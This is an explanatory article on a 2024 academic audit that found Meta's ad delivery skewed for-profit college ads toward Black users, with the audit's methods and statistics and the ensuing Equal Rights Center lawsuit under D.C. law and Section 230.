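# Race and the delivery of college ads on Meta: the 2024 audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann

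## How Meta decides who sees an ad, and how outsiders can measure delivery by race

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram describe the people they want to reach and set a budget, and software run by Meta, which owns both platforms, chooses which of those people see the ad. Between April 2023 and April 2024, three computer scientists, Basileal Imana and Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University and John Heidemann of the University of Southern California, tested whether that software treats Black and White users alike when the ad is for a college. They bought ads in pairs, one for a for-profit college (a college run as a business) and one for a public college, and compared the race of the people who saw each. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reported that Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit ads. Meta does not tell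 advertisers anyone's race, so the researchers first needed a way to measure it.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

An advertiser first chooses who may see an ad, which is called ad targeting. Meta's algorithms then choose which of those people do see it, which is called ad delivery. Delivery matters because budgets are small compared with audiences. A college might target every adult in North Carolina, but $50 would reach a few thousand of them at most, and Meta chooses which ones.

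Public concern began with targeting. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica ran housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and Meta and other platforms later restricted the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. Those restrictions don't apply to delivery, so an advertiser can target everyone and still reach a skewed audience.

Delivery works through auctions. Each time a user's feed has room for an ad, Meta gathers the ads whose audience includes that user and gives each one a score:

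total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Meta shows the ad with the highest total value, which combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and a quality score, so a lower bidder can beat a higher one. Instagram's help pages define the estimated action rate as how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. Meta's models may base it on the user's activity on and off the company's apps. The quality score draws on feedback from people who have viewed or hidden the ad, and on signs of a poor ad such as sensational language.

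Meta usually sets the bid for each user on the advertiser's behalf, out of the stated budget. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that the advertiser sees none of them. The advertiser does choose a goal, which Facebook uses "to decide which people get your ad", according to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer page updated in June 2026. In the college audit, the goal was website traffic, so Meta had reason to look for people likely to click.

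Suppose an advertiser targets 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y, and Meta bids $2 per click for all of them. Meta predicts that 2% of group X and 1% of group Y will click, and the quality score adds one cent to the ad's total value. That total is five cents for a user in group X ($2 × 0.02 plus one cent) and three cents for a user in group Y ($2 × 0.01 plus one cent). If the best rival ad is equally likely to score anything from zero to ten cents, this ad wins 50% of its auctions for group X and 30% for group Y, so it reaches 500 people from group X and 300 from group Y. The recipients are 62.5% group X, even though the advertiser targeted the two groups equally.

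Meta can make such predictions before anyone has clicked. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran ads with pictures made 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Across all US users, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interest, compared with about 45% for those of stereotypically female interest. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so some automatic reading of the images must have steered the ads.

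Meta does not dispute that its delivery system shows different ads to different kinds of people. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Meta, studied 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. They describe the resulting differences in audience as intentional. They then looked only at tests whose versions had the same target audience, budget and bid settings. When the advertiser wanted conversions, such as sales or sign-ups, 14.4% of the measured user traits still differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation between versions. When it wanted only awareness, about 5% did. The traits included age, gender, language and many behaviours, but not race.

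### Why one ad proves little, and what a pair adds

Meta gives outsiders little data for measuring whether ad delivery differs by race. Its reports break down an ad's recipients by age, gender and location, but only as totals. They omit race and the scores that decided the auctions.

Even a full count by race would not show whether Meta's predictions caused a skew, because they are only one influence on who sees an ad. More White users than Black users may be online that day, or rival advertisers may be paying more to reach one group. Ali and colleagues ran an identical ad at different budgets and found that the audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones, apparently because women cost more to reach. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) cite earlier work that found the same effect in ads for science and technology careers. Studies that only observe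 finished campaigns still face this problem, which is why *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) makes no causal claim about algorithmic bias.

Paired ads address this second problem. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same audience, budget and settings, and looks only at the difference between them. In the invented example, a second ad might have a predicted click rate of 1.5% in both groups. Its total value would be four cents for everyone, so it would reach 400 people from each group. If twice as many people from group X were online, it would reach 800 from group X and 400 from group Y. Group X would then make up 67% of the people reached, and an auditor who had run only that ad would wrongly suspect bias. For the first ad, run alongside it, the share would be 77%. The extra people online from group X could not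 by themselves produce this ten-point gap between the ads.

The control is good but not perfect. Suppose rival ads never score below four cents for group Y, while for group X their scores range from zero upwards as before. An ad that Meta scores at five cents for everybody will win some auctions in group Y, but an ad that it scores at four cents for everybody will win none. The two ads then reach different mixes of people, although Meta predicted no difference between the groups for either ad. The gap still comes from Meta's scoring, but only because Meta scored one ad higher than the other for everybody. Auditors can limit this effect by making the two ads as alike as possible, but they can't rule it out while the scores stay hidden.

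### Letting region stand in for race

Meta did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, but an auditor could infer it from their location. Meta lets an advertiser upload a list of names and addresses, which it matches to accounts to create a Custom Audience. In 2023 and 2024 it also reported how many people an ad had reached in each media market, a group of counties that receive the same television stations. North Carolina publishes its voter register, which records each voter's race. An auditor could therefore build an audience with voters of only one race from each media market, then use Meta's counts by market to estimate how many people of each race saw the ad.

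An auditor could upload a list containing only Black voters from Raleigh and White voters from Charlotte, then target both college ads at that list. Suppose the for-profit college's ad reaches 600 people in Raleigh and 400 in Charlotte, while the public college's ad reaches 500 in each. Because everyone on the list from Raleigh is Black, 60% of the for-profit ad's recipients were Black, compared with 50% for the public college's ad. The paper's measure of skew, D, is the first share minus the second, which is ten percentage points in this example.

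People in Raleigh might simply like that particular college, whatever their race. Pairing removes any effect of place that touches both ads equally, such as a holiday in Charlotte, but not a local taste for one of the two. Ali and colleagues had the same worry about housing ads, since one city might want cheap houses and another luxury rentals regardless of the residents' race. The auditor therefore repeats the test with a flipped audience, made up of Black voters from Charlotte and White voters from Raleigh. If race drove the first result, the 600 recipients are now in Charlotte and D is again ten points. If place drove it, the 600 are still in Raleigh, where everyone on the list is now White, so the Black share of the for-profit ad's recipients drops to 40% and D becomes minus ten. If both played a part, D keeps its sign when race has the stronger effect and changes sign when place does.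 If the two effects simply add up, the average of D across the two runs is the effect of race alone.

The audit's audiences came from seven media markets, split into two groups, and each audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 White voters. Imana and colleagues used different random sets of voters for repeat runs so that what Meta had learned from one test would not affect the next.

In the 2019 study, about 10% of delivery went to voters outside the mapped regions, who had moved or were travelling, and the auditors could not assign those people a race. A smaller number must be assigned the wrong race. For example, a Black voter from the Raleigh list who opens Facebook while visiting Charlotte is counted as White. These errors mix the two groups, so they should make a real skew look smaller, not create a false one.

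A harder limit is that only a few states record race in their public voter files. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied audits that infer race instead, for instance from surname and address. They found that inference errors hide skew, and they developed a correction. The college audit did not need this correction because it used voters' self-reported race, but it covers only registered voters who are Black or White.

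### From job ads to college ads

Ali and colleagues were the first to use paired ads in this way, and they also worked out the regional method for race. They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to the same North Carolina audience on the same budget. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were 72% White and 90% male, while those who saw the ads for taxi drivers were 75% Black. The audiences reached by their housing ads also varied, from 51% to 72% Black. Every ad in each set had the same targeting, so the advertiser's targeting could not have caused these differences.

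Meta had a possible defence, at least for job ads, because US employment law lets an employer prefer people with the qualifications the work requires. If more men than women have worked in lumber, an algorithm that shows lumber jobs to men may only be reflecting that difference in experience.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) chose pairs of job ads so that differences in qualifications could not explain a gender skew in delivery. Each pair advertised the same job at two employers whose workforces differed by gender. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. On Facebook,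 the ad for the employer with more women went to a larger share of women in all three pairs. Ads for the same jobs on LinkedIn showed almost no skew, which is evidence that the method does not produce a skew on every platform.

The college audit applies this design to race by comparing ads for public and for-profit colleges in the US. The two kinds of college offer opportunities that look alike to the person who sees the ad, but their enrolment has differed by race. In the 2022 federal data that Imana and colleagues used, Black students made up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have also been accused of aiming their recruitment at racial minorities. Meta's models learn from how a user and similar people have interacted with an institution in the past. The authors therefore expected a Black user to get a higher relevance score than a White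 user for a for-profit college's ad, even if the advertiser targeted both equally. Education was also among Meta's eight largest advertiser categories, and the bias-reduction system that Meta built for housing, employment and credit ads after a legal settlement did not cover it.

Imana and colleagues also chose colleges because of research finding that people who attended for-profit ones defaulted on their loans more often than comparable students elsewhere, earned less and were less likely to have a job. The works they cite range from a 2013 article by the economists David Deming, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz to a 2023 Federal Reserve report on household finances. A 2019 paper by Suzanne Kahn and colleagues warned of high debt and bad outcomes for Black students in particular. In slides for their conference talk, Imana and colleagues add that more than 30 for-profit schools have been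 investigated over marketing complaints such as inflated job prospects.

The summary gives the direction of these gaps but not their size, and an average over a whole sector is weak evidence about any one college. Still, the gaps change what a skew in delivery means. With job and housing ads, a skew harms the people who never see the ad, whereas with for-profit colleges the main worry is harm to the people who see it more often and enrol.

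## The college ad experiments and what they found

### Choosing the colleges

Imana and colleagues formed the pairs using College Scorecard, the US Department of Education's public database. They listed four-year for-profit colleges whose enrolment leaned Black and four-year public colleges whose enrolment leaned White. They kept those that admitted at least about half their applicants, because a selective college might suit some users' school records better than others'. The colleges also had to offer part-time degrees online, so that distance from campus would matter less. Each needed at least 5,000 students, an active Meta page and ads already running on Meta, so that Meta's models had data to learn from.

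Three for-profit colleges and nine public ones met these conditions. The researchers ranked the for-profit colleges by how far Black enrolment exceeded White enrolment, ranked the public ones by the reverse, and paired them by rank.

| For-profit college | Black / White students | Public college | Black / White students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% / 13% | Colorado State University | 7% / 64% |
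| Monroe College | 42% / 3% | Arizona State University | 7% / 58% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% / 26% | Fort Hays State University | 2% / 50% |

The audit included all three eligible for-profit colleges, but the researchers chose the public colleges for their contrast with them. They were looking for skew where it was most likely to appear, so their results are not an average for all colleges. The contrast is also much weaker in the last pair than in the first.

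### Running the ads and measuring skew

Each test used one pair of ads and one audience of 30,000 voters. Both ads ran for the same 24 hours with the "Traffic" objective and a budget of $50 each. The researchers waited for Meta to approve both ads before starting either, and targeted them using only the voter list and a limit to the United States. They then repeated the test on a flipped audience. The 36 ads in the three main experiments cost no more than $1,800 in total.

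For each ad, the researchers calculated the Black share of the recipients whose race they could infer:

s = Black recipients ÷ (Black recipients + White recipients)

As before, D is the for-profit ad's share minus the public college's. Even if Meta treated the two ads identically, D would rarely be exactly zero, because two samples from one crowd always differ a little. A Z-test compares D with the differences that chance usually produces:

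Z = D ÷ √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each ad, and s is now the Black share of both groups combined. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only the predicted skew, with the for-profit ad going to more Black users. The authors counted a result as statistically significant if Z was above 1.64, which chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

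The neutral ads for Strayer, a for-profit college, and Colorado State, a public one, had matching text and a campus picture or logo, with no people. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), filed when the civil rights group sued Meta over the audit's findings, gives exact percentages for one test. The for-profit college's ad had an audience that was 54.00% Black, compared with 46.61% for the public college's ad. The complaint does not name the colleges, but the numbers match the flipped-audience test of this pair.

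The Black and White percentages in the complaint add up to slightly less than 100%, presumably because a few recipients were outside the mapped regions. With those recipients excluded, the shares are 54.2% and 46.7%, so D is 0.075. Strayer's ad reached 1,931 people and Colorado State's reached 1,824, which makes the standard error 0.0163. Dividing D by the standard error gives a Z of about 4.6, in line with the 4.58 that Imana and colleagues report. Chance alone would produce a Z that high about twice in a million tries.

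The list had equal numbers of Black and White voters, so a Black voter on it was about 18% more likely than a White voter to see Strayer's ad and about 12% less likely to see Colorado State's. Because other advertisers' bids could have shifted both figures, the evidence about Meta comes from the difference between them.

### Neutral ads and realistic ads

The second experiment used the same colleges but replaced the neutral ads with realistic ones copied from the colleges' own ads. The table shows D in percentage points for both experiments, with Z in brackets.

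| Pair | Neutral, original audience | Neutral, flipped | Realistic, original audience | Realistic, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 (4.06) | 7 (4.58) | 10 (6.04) | 11 (6.33) |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 (2.67) | 5 (3.05) | 9 (5.53) | 12 (6.77) |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 (2.07) | 2 (1.32) | 12 (7.32) | 13 (7.43) |

With neutral ads, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the skew was significant in all but one, American InterContinental on the flipped audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that this pair's smaller enrolment gap may explain its smaller skew.

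Running six tests makes a false positive more likely, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann also applied Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold for significance based on the number of tests. All five results that had been significant remained so. The weakest, with a Z of 2.07, passed only because the test was one-sided. A two-sided test, which allows for skew in either direction, would have left four significant results.

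The agreement between the two runs is more reassuring than any single Z. If local tastes had driven the results, D should have changed when the researchers swapped the regions. With neutral ads, the two runs differ by only about one point, less than the two or so that chance alone would typically produce.

With realistic ads, the skew was statistically significant in all six tests, and its average rose from about 4.5 percentage points to about 11. In one of these tests, the audience was 54.56% Black for the for-profit college's ad and 42.35% Black for the public college's, according to the Equal Rights Center.

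The realistic ads showed people's faces. When the researchers sorted the colleges' past ads by the apparent race of the people in them, they found more Black faces than White in the for-profit colleges' ads and the opposite in the public colleges' ads. So they chose an ad with a Black person for each for-profit college and one with a White person for each public college. These ads are closer to what users see, but the race of the person pictured changed along with the type of college.

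The pictures probably account for much of the extra skew. American InterContinental had the smallest skew with neutral ads and the largest with realistic ones, although its enrolment and partner were the same for both. In a 2022 study cited by the Equal Rights Center, researchers at Northeastern University varied only the person shown in an ad and found that Meta delivered the ad to Black users more often when the person was Black than when the person was White.

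Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta amplifies the cues in colleges' own ads. That seems right, but a college that chooses its pictures by race shares responsibility for the skew, so the neutral ads are better evidence of Meta's role. Running each college's ad once with a Black face and once with a White one would show how much of the larger skew in the colleges' own ads comes from the picture.

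### Colleges with past legal trouble

For the third experiment, the researchers picked DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, the three largest universities on a list of colleges that had faced legal action, and paired them with the same three public colleges, again using realistic ads. In all six tests, the public college's ad reached an audience with a smaller share of Black users, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The gap between DeVry and Colorado State was about eight percentage points in both runs. In one of them, DeVry's ad reached an audience that was 52.56% Black, compared with 44.26% for Colorado State's. The gap between Grand Canyon and Fort Hays State was about five points in both runs.

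Keiser's skew against Arizona State was only one or two points, with Z values of 0.85 and 1.06, so chance could easily explain it. (The paper numbers the Keiser and Grand Canyon pairs inconsistently; these figures follow the captions on its charts.)

Keiser was also a poor example of a for-profit college, having been non-profit since 2011. Imana and colleagues called all three schools "for-profit" and "historically predatory" in the version they posted on 2 June 2024, and credited the list to the Department of Education. In the revision of 18 July, they called them private schools with "prior legal scrutiny", noted Keiser's change of status, and credited the list to Veterans Education Success, a group that had submitted it to one of the department's advisory committees. The erratum describes these changes as clarified language, and the results stayed the same.

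Grand Canyon's for-profit status has changed since the audit. The university separated from a publicly traded company, Grand Canyon Education, in 2018, but the Department of Education kept treating it as for-profit because of their close financial ties. Unglesbee (2025), in *Education Department recognizes Grand Canyon University as a nonprofit*, reported that the department reversed its position in December 2025.

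The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also sued the university in 2023, alleging that it had misled doctoral students about costs and misrepresented itself as a non-profit. The FTC voted on 15 August 2025 to dismiss the case. According to Higher Ed Dive, the commissioners cited setbacks in court and the government's reversal of a large fine over similar allegations.

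Only DeVry was indisputably a for-profit college when the ads ran, so this experiment adds less than the other two to the comparison between for-profit and public colleges. The dispute over the other colleges' status does not change whom Meta showed the ads to in 2023 and 2024.

### Repeating the tests in Florida and North Carolina

The researchers also ran the neutral and realistic ads for the original three pairs using whole states instead of media markets. One audience had Black voters from Florida and White voters from North Carolina, and the flipped audience had the reverse. The for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users in all twelve tests, and the difference was significant in ten. The other two tests used neutral ads for American InterContinental.

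The raw shares of Black viewers varied much more between runs than they had within North Carolina. American InterContinental's realistic ad had an audience that was about 52% Black in the first run and 70% Black in the flipped one, so that ad alone would have been useless as a measure of race.

Imana and colleagues report skews of 12 and 17 points for these two runs, which puts the Black share for the paired ad, from Fort Hays State, at roughly 40% and then 53%. Both ads therefore shifted towards Black users when the Black voters were the ones in North Carolina, which suggests that Meta was delivering more of both ads in that state. The researchers suspect that people use the platform differently in the two states, but only Meta has the data to check.

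These repeats also add evidence about the weakest pair. American InterContinental's neutral ads produced a significant skew in only one of four runs, but the skew was in the same direction in all four. If the runs were independent, their combined Z is about 2.5 (the sum of the four Z values divided by the square root of four), so a small skew of about two points is more likely than none.

### Could relevance explain the skew?

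Facebook has long maintained that it shows ads to the people most likely to find them relevant, as The Intercept noted in its report on the audit. When the audit's researchers found gender skew in job ads in 2021, a spokesperson said the system tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in". Meta could accept the college ad numbers and defend them the same way, by arguing that if Black users are more interested than White users in Strayer, it is right to show them more Strayer ads. Its statement about the college audit did not make this argument or dispute the findings. It called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said Meta was building technology to make more progress.

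Pairing the ads does not answer the relevance argument, because any difference in how much Black and White users prefer Strayer to Colorado State remains in D. In their earlier work on job ads, the researchers dealt with a similar problem by pairing employers that wanted the same skills. There is no equally simple way to find two colleges that interest both groups to the same degree.

Korolova rejected the relevance defence in an interview with The Intercept. She said outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's algorithms reflect what a person wants or reproduce biases in the historical data used to train them. The algorithms may also be optimising for clicks rather than for what people intend to do in the real world. In her view, Meta should have to prove that its delivery reflects real preferences.

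The audit cannot establish whether the skew reflects real differences in users' preferences. The argument for placing the burden of proof on Meta is that only Meta has the evidence. It could compare the predicted and actual click rates of Black and White users for each ad. If its models overestimated Black users' interest in for-profit colleges, the skew would clearly be an error. If the predictions were accurate, Meta's defence would be stronger, though only with respect to clicks.

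Even accurate predictions of what people will click on can reflect how they were treated in the past. Meta conceded this in a January 2023 report quoted by the Equal Rights Center, writing that where historical injustice has shaped access to economic opportunity, "people's own preferences and behavior may reflect circumstances shaped by these injustices". If for-profit colleges have spent years recruiting Black students, more Black users may know their names and click on their ads. A perfectly accurate model would then continue that pattern by showing Black users more of these ads.

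Korolova also argued that society considers some kinds of advertising too important to be targeted according to past trends or preferences. For example, it is illegal to withhold ads for homes in White neighbourhoods from Black buyers, whatever the history of those neighbourhoods. Imana and colleagues use a similar standard in their later work on inferred race. They define fair delivery as giving everyone in the target audience the same chance of seeing the ad, based on legal requirements for areas such as jobs and housing. By that standard, a skew is unfair even if it matches people's interests, so the disagreement with Meta is partly about what fairness requires.

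Tests of housing ads have tried at least once to separate users' interest from their race. The US Department of Justice sued Meta in 2022 after tests with ads for homes in a mostly Black town and a mostly White one. According to the Equal Rights Center, the department alleged that further tests had shown that the racial gaps did not come from users' "specific, expressed interest" in living in either town. Meta settled, so no court ruled on that evidence. A similar test for colleges would need Black and White users who had shown the same interest in the same college.

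### How far the results reach

The audit compared six private colleges with only three public ones. Colorado State was paired with both Strayer and DeVry, so anything unusual about how Meta scored Colorado State's ads would have affected both results. The researchers also could not remove a few differences between the neutral ads, such as the college's name, its picture or logo, and the linked website.

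Imana and colleagues acknowledge that family ties to a college or familiarity with its name could affect how relevant an ad is to someone. They tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and sampling voters at random from states with no particular link to the colleges. Random sampling makes it unlikely that a cluster of alumni distorted one run, but it cannot remove a difference that exists across the whole population. Strayer, for example, is probably better known among Black voters because 79% of its students are Black. Someone who accepts Meta's relevance argument would consider this an innocent explanation for the skew, while Imana and colleagues consider it one of the ways past recruitment could affect delivery.

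The results cover registered voters in North Carolina and, in the repeats, Florida. Extending them to most other states would require inferring people's race. When Imana and colleagues tried a standard inference method on North Carolina voters, 47% of the people it labelled Black at the threshold Meta uses were White. Errors that large would make a true skew of five points, about the average for neutral ads in the college audit, look like less than two points, and an audit of the same size would usually miss it. The researchers' correction for these errors recovered such skews in simulations, but they have not yet tested it on real ads.

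The audit measured who saw the ads, not who clicked, applied or enrolled. Imana and colleagues cite a median marketing cost of more than $4,000 for each student a for-profit college recruits, so a $50 ad would rarely produce one. Measuring the effect on enrolment would take far larger budgets or the colleges' own records. Colleges may also ask Meta to optimize for applications instead of website visits. Meta would then be predicting a different action, and the skew could be larger or smaller.

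## Civil rights law and the lawsuit Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The audit measured who saw the college ads, but not why Meta chose those people. Imana and colleagues argue that the law may not require an explanation. They say Meta may be liable for disparate impact, a kind of discrimination that courts judge by its outcome, and would then have to justify the racial difference in who saw the ads or change its algorithms.

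### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, as when a landlord turns away applicants because they are Black. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face causes an unjustified difference in outcomes between protected groups. The textbook case is an employer that requires a high-school diploma for work that doesn't need one, in a place where Black applicants are less likely to have one. The applicants don't have to prove that the employer meant to exclude them.

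If Meta's models used race, or a deliberate stand-in for it, to decide who sees a college ad, that could be disparate treatment. Disparate impact could apply if the models used only people's past clicks and the result still differed by race. The audit cannot distinguish between the two, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann relied on disparate impact.

Bringing a disparate impact claim is harder than Imana and colleagues suggest. They write that a significant difference by race is enough, whatever caused it, but courts usually also require the plaintiff to name a specific practice and show that it produced the difference. The audit's paired ads help here because they trace the difference to Meta's delivery. The defendant can then try to justify the practice, and the audit helps much less with that question because it cannot test Meta's relevance defence.

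### What federal law covers

The paper cites the "Civil Rights Act of 1974", but the Act dates from 1964. Title VI of the Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. This includes colleges that take federal student aid, but selling ads to those colleges does not by itself bring a company under Title VI.

Private plaintiffs also have to show intent. The law firm Akerman cites *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the 2001 case in which the Supreme Court ruled out private suits over disparate impact under Title VI. A college that targeted Black and White users equally and let Meta choose which of them saw its ads would be hard to accuse of intentional discrimination.

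Federal agencies' Title VI regulations used to prohibit discriminatory effects (disparate impact) as well as discriminatory intent, so the Department of Education could in principle have investigated a college over who saw its ads. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to re-evaluate pending cases, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ drops disparate impact liability from Title VI*. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December that year. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) did the same on 24 July 2026, as did the Department of Health and Human Services, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

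NT Lakis points out in *DOJ drops disparate impact, affirmative action from Title VI rules* that private plaintiffs already could not bring these claims, so the end of agency enforcement leaves nobody to pursue them. That could change if a court strikes down the new rules. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expected a legal challenge to the education rule. They also noted that state civil rights laws remain in force, and the lawsuit over the college ads relies on local law of that kind.

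### The route through D.C. law

The Equal Rights Center sued Meta in the D.C. Superior Court on 11 February 2025 under two local laws, one on discrimination and one on consumer protection.

The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids a "place of public accommodation" from denying anyone the full and equal enjoyment of its services wholly or partly because of race. The term covers hotels and restaurants, but also anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, even if the service is free or the provider has no premises there. The Equal Rights Center argues that Facebook and Instagram fit this definition and that personalised ads are one of their services, which users receive in exchange for their data. It says ads serve users by telling them about opportunities they would not have known to look for, though many users would not call ads a service.

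Another clause of the Act makes a practice unlawful if it has "the effect or consequence" of violating the Act's other provisions. Disparate-impact claims rest on this clause, which the changes to Title VI do not affect. The Equal Rights Center alleges that Meta delivers college ads partly because of users' race or proxies for it. It also makes a disparate-impact claim, alleging that Meta's algorithms have a discriminatory effect even if they are neutral.

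The D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act allows the Equal Rights Center to sue. Under the Act, a public interest organisation can bring a case on behalf of consumers who could have sued themselves, provided the organisation has a close enough connection to their interests. D.C. courts have held that a business can violate this Act by violating the Human Rights Act in its dealings with consumers. The Center could therefore bring its discrimination claim without first finding a Black user who had missed a public college's ad, which would be hard because users don't know which ads Meta has not shown them.

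The group's second claim is that Meta deceives its users. Meta tells them that it picks ads for their relevance and value to each person, but according to the Equal Rights Center, it does not tell them that race plays a part. The group wants the court to order Meta to stop and to award damages, including punitive damages.

### What the suit takes from the audit

The complaint's only measurements of college ads come from the audit. The Equal Rights Center describes all three of the audit's main experiments and gives exact percentages for one test from each. The group specializes in civil rights testing, such as sending people to hail taxis and recording who gets picked up, but it reports no ad tests of its own.

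The rest of its evidence is indirect. It cites the earlier studies of job and housing ads, the federal housing case that Meta settled, and complaints about for-profit colleges. It also describes how Meta could work out a user's race, such as from photos, group memberships or friends. In one instance, Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity.

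The audit's audiences were voters in North Carolina and Florida, but the suit is on behalf of Black users in the District of Columbia. To show that D.C. has an audience for college ads, the Equal Rights Center cites the 3,403 residents who applied through the Common App, a shared admissions service, in 2023–24. It has no figures on which ads they saw. Meta probably delivers college ads in Washington much as it does elsewhere, but the group will need evidence of that at trial.

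The other gap is that the audit found a racial difference in who saw the ads but didn't show that Meta's system uses race or proxies for it, which the Equal Rights Center alleges. A system may be able to infer someone's race without using it to deliver an ad. The Center needs to prove the use of race or proxies for its disparate-treatment claim, but not for its disparate-impact claim.

### Meta's arguments for dismissal

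Meta asked the court to dismiss the case on 4 April 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected all of Meta's arguments on 24 July in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Meta first argued that the Equal Rights Center lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It said the group had not identified consumers who could have sued themselves, and had made "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received the ads. Williams replied that "Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District of Columbia" was specific enough for standing, which did not depend on whether the group would win. The D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, had already let groups sue on behalf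 of the general public.

Meta has since made a different, possibly better, argument about standing in another case, which the Consumer Federation of America brought in the same court over scam ads. In its *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Meta points out that its terms of service require users to bring disputes in California, and argues that a group can't sue in Washington on behalf of users who can't sue there themselves. Superior Court judges have accepted this reasoning in cases about hotels and car rental, and two of those cases were before the D.C. Court of Appeals in June 2026. A ruling for the companies could also threaten the college ads case, because standing under this statute is a question of jurisdiction, which courts cannot ignore.

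Meta also argued that the Equal Rights Center had relied on the wrong part of the Human Rights Act. A separate clause prohibits publishing advertisements that indicate a business will unlawfully refuse someone service. None of the college ads did that, so on Meta's reading there was no violation. Williams held that the clause was irrelevant. It would apply if Meta had advertised that its services were unavailable to Black users, but the complaint was about Meta steering ordinary ads by race.

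On discrimination itself, Meta said the group had not adequately alleged intent or an "unjustified disparate impact". Williams mainly addressed causation. She said the Equal Rights Center had identified a practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, and had linked it to a disparity in which Black users were more likely to see certain ads. She did not discuss the word "unjustified", so Meta can still argue that relevance justifies the skew.

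She said little about intent either. In an earlier passage she found that the group had made an "archetypal allegation" under the public accommodations clause, meaning it had alleged each thing the clause requires. She did not find that Meta had discriminated, and at that stage she could not have. Some accounts have mistaken the allegation for a finding. The summary above a Brookings commentary on the case, for example, states that the court held "this was 'archetypal' discrimination".

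Meta's last argument on D.C. law was that the Equal Rights Center had not identified any misrepresentations, and that the statements it quoted were not misleading as a matter of law. Williams pointed to three alleged misrepresentations, all about Meta matching ads to people by relevance or value without disclosing the role of race. She added that the statute does not require anyone to have been misled. That doesn't fully answer Meta's argument that its statements could not mislead, and the Equal Rights Center will have to return to the point. If Meta's predictions of relevance are accurate for individual users, the deception claim will be harder to prove.

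### Section 230 and the steering of ads

Meta's broadest defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under this 1996 federal law, an online service cannot be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The colleges had written the ads, so Meta argued that it was not liable for showing them.

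Williams followed an earlier ruling by Judge Neal Kravitz of the same court in the District's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. Bloomberg Law reported that decision in *Meta's Section 230 Claim Fails in Bid to Escape Kids Harm Case* (2024). Kravitz held that the immunity covers only harms that arise from particular third-party content. It does not apply merely because the harm would not have happened without such content, since almost any claim against a social media company would meet that test.

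Williams concluded that the Equal Rights Center was suing over Meta's steering of ads, not their content, and that Section 230 did not justify dismissing the case. The alleged harm comes from Meta showing one college's ad more to Black users and another's more to White users, which could happen even if every ad were truthful. The group is not asking Meta to remove or rewrite either ad. If a student instead sued Meta because she had believed a college ad that lied about graduates' salaries, the harm would come from the ad's content, and Section 230 would normally protect Meta.

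The strongest objection is that deciding who sees what is part of publishing. Meta argued in the scam ads case that decisions on how to "disseminate third-party content" are at the core of what Section 230 protects. It relied on *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which a federal appeals court treated a dating app's matching features as tools "meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". It also cited *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which two other federal appeals courts applied Section 230 to claims about Facebook's recommendation algorithms. On this view, using an algorithm to choose what each reader sees is an editorial decision, and Williams's distinction would leave little of the immunity, since every feed steers content.

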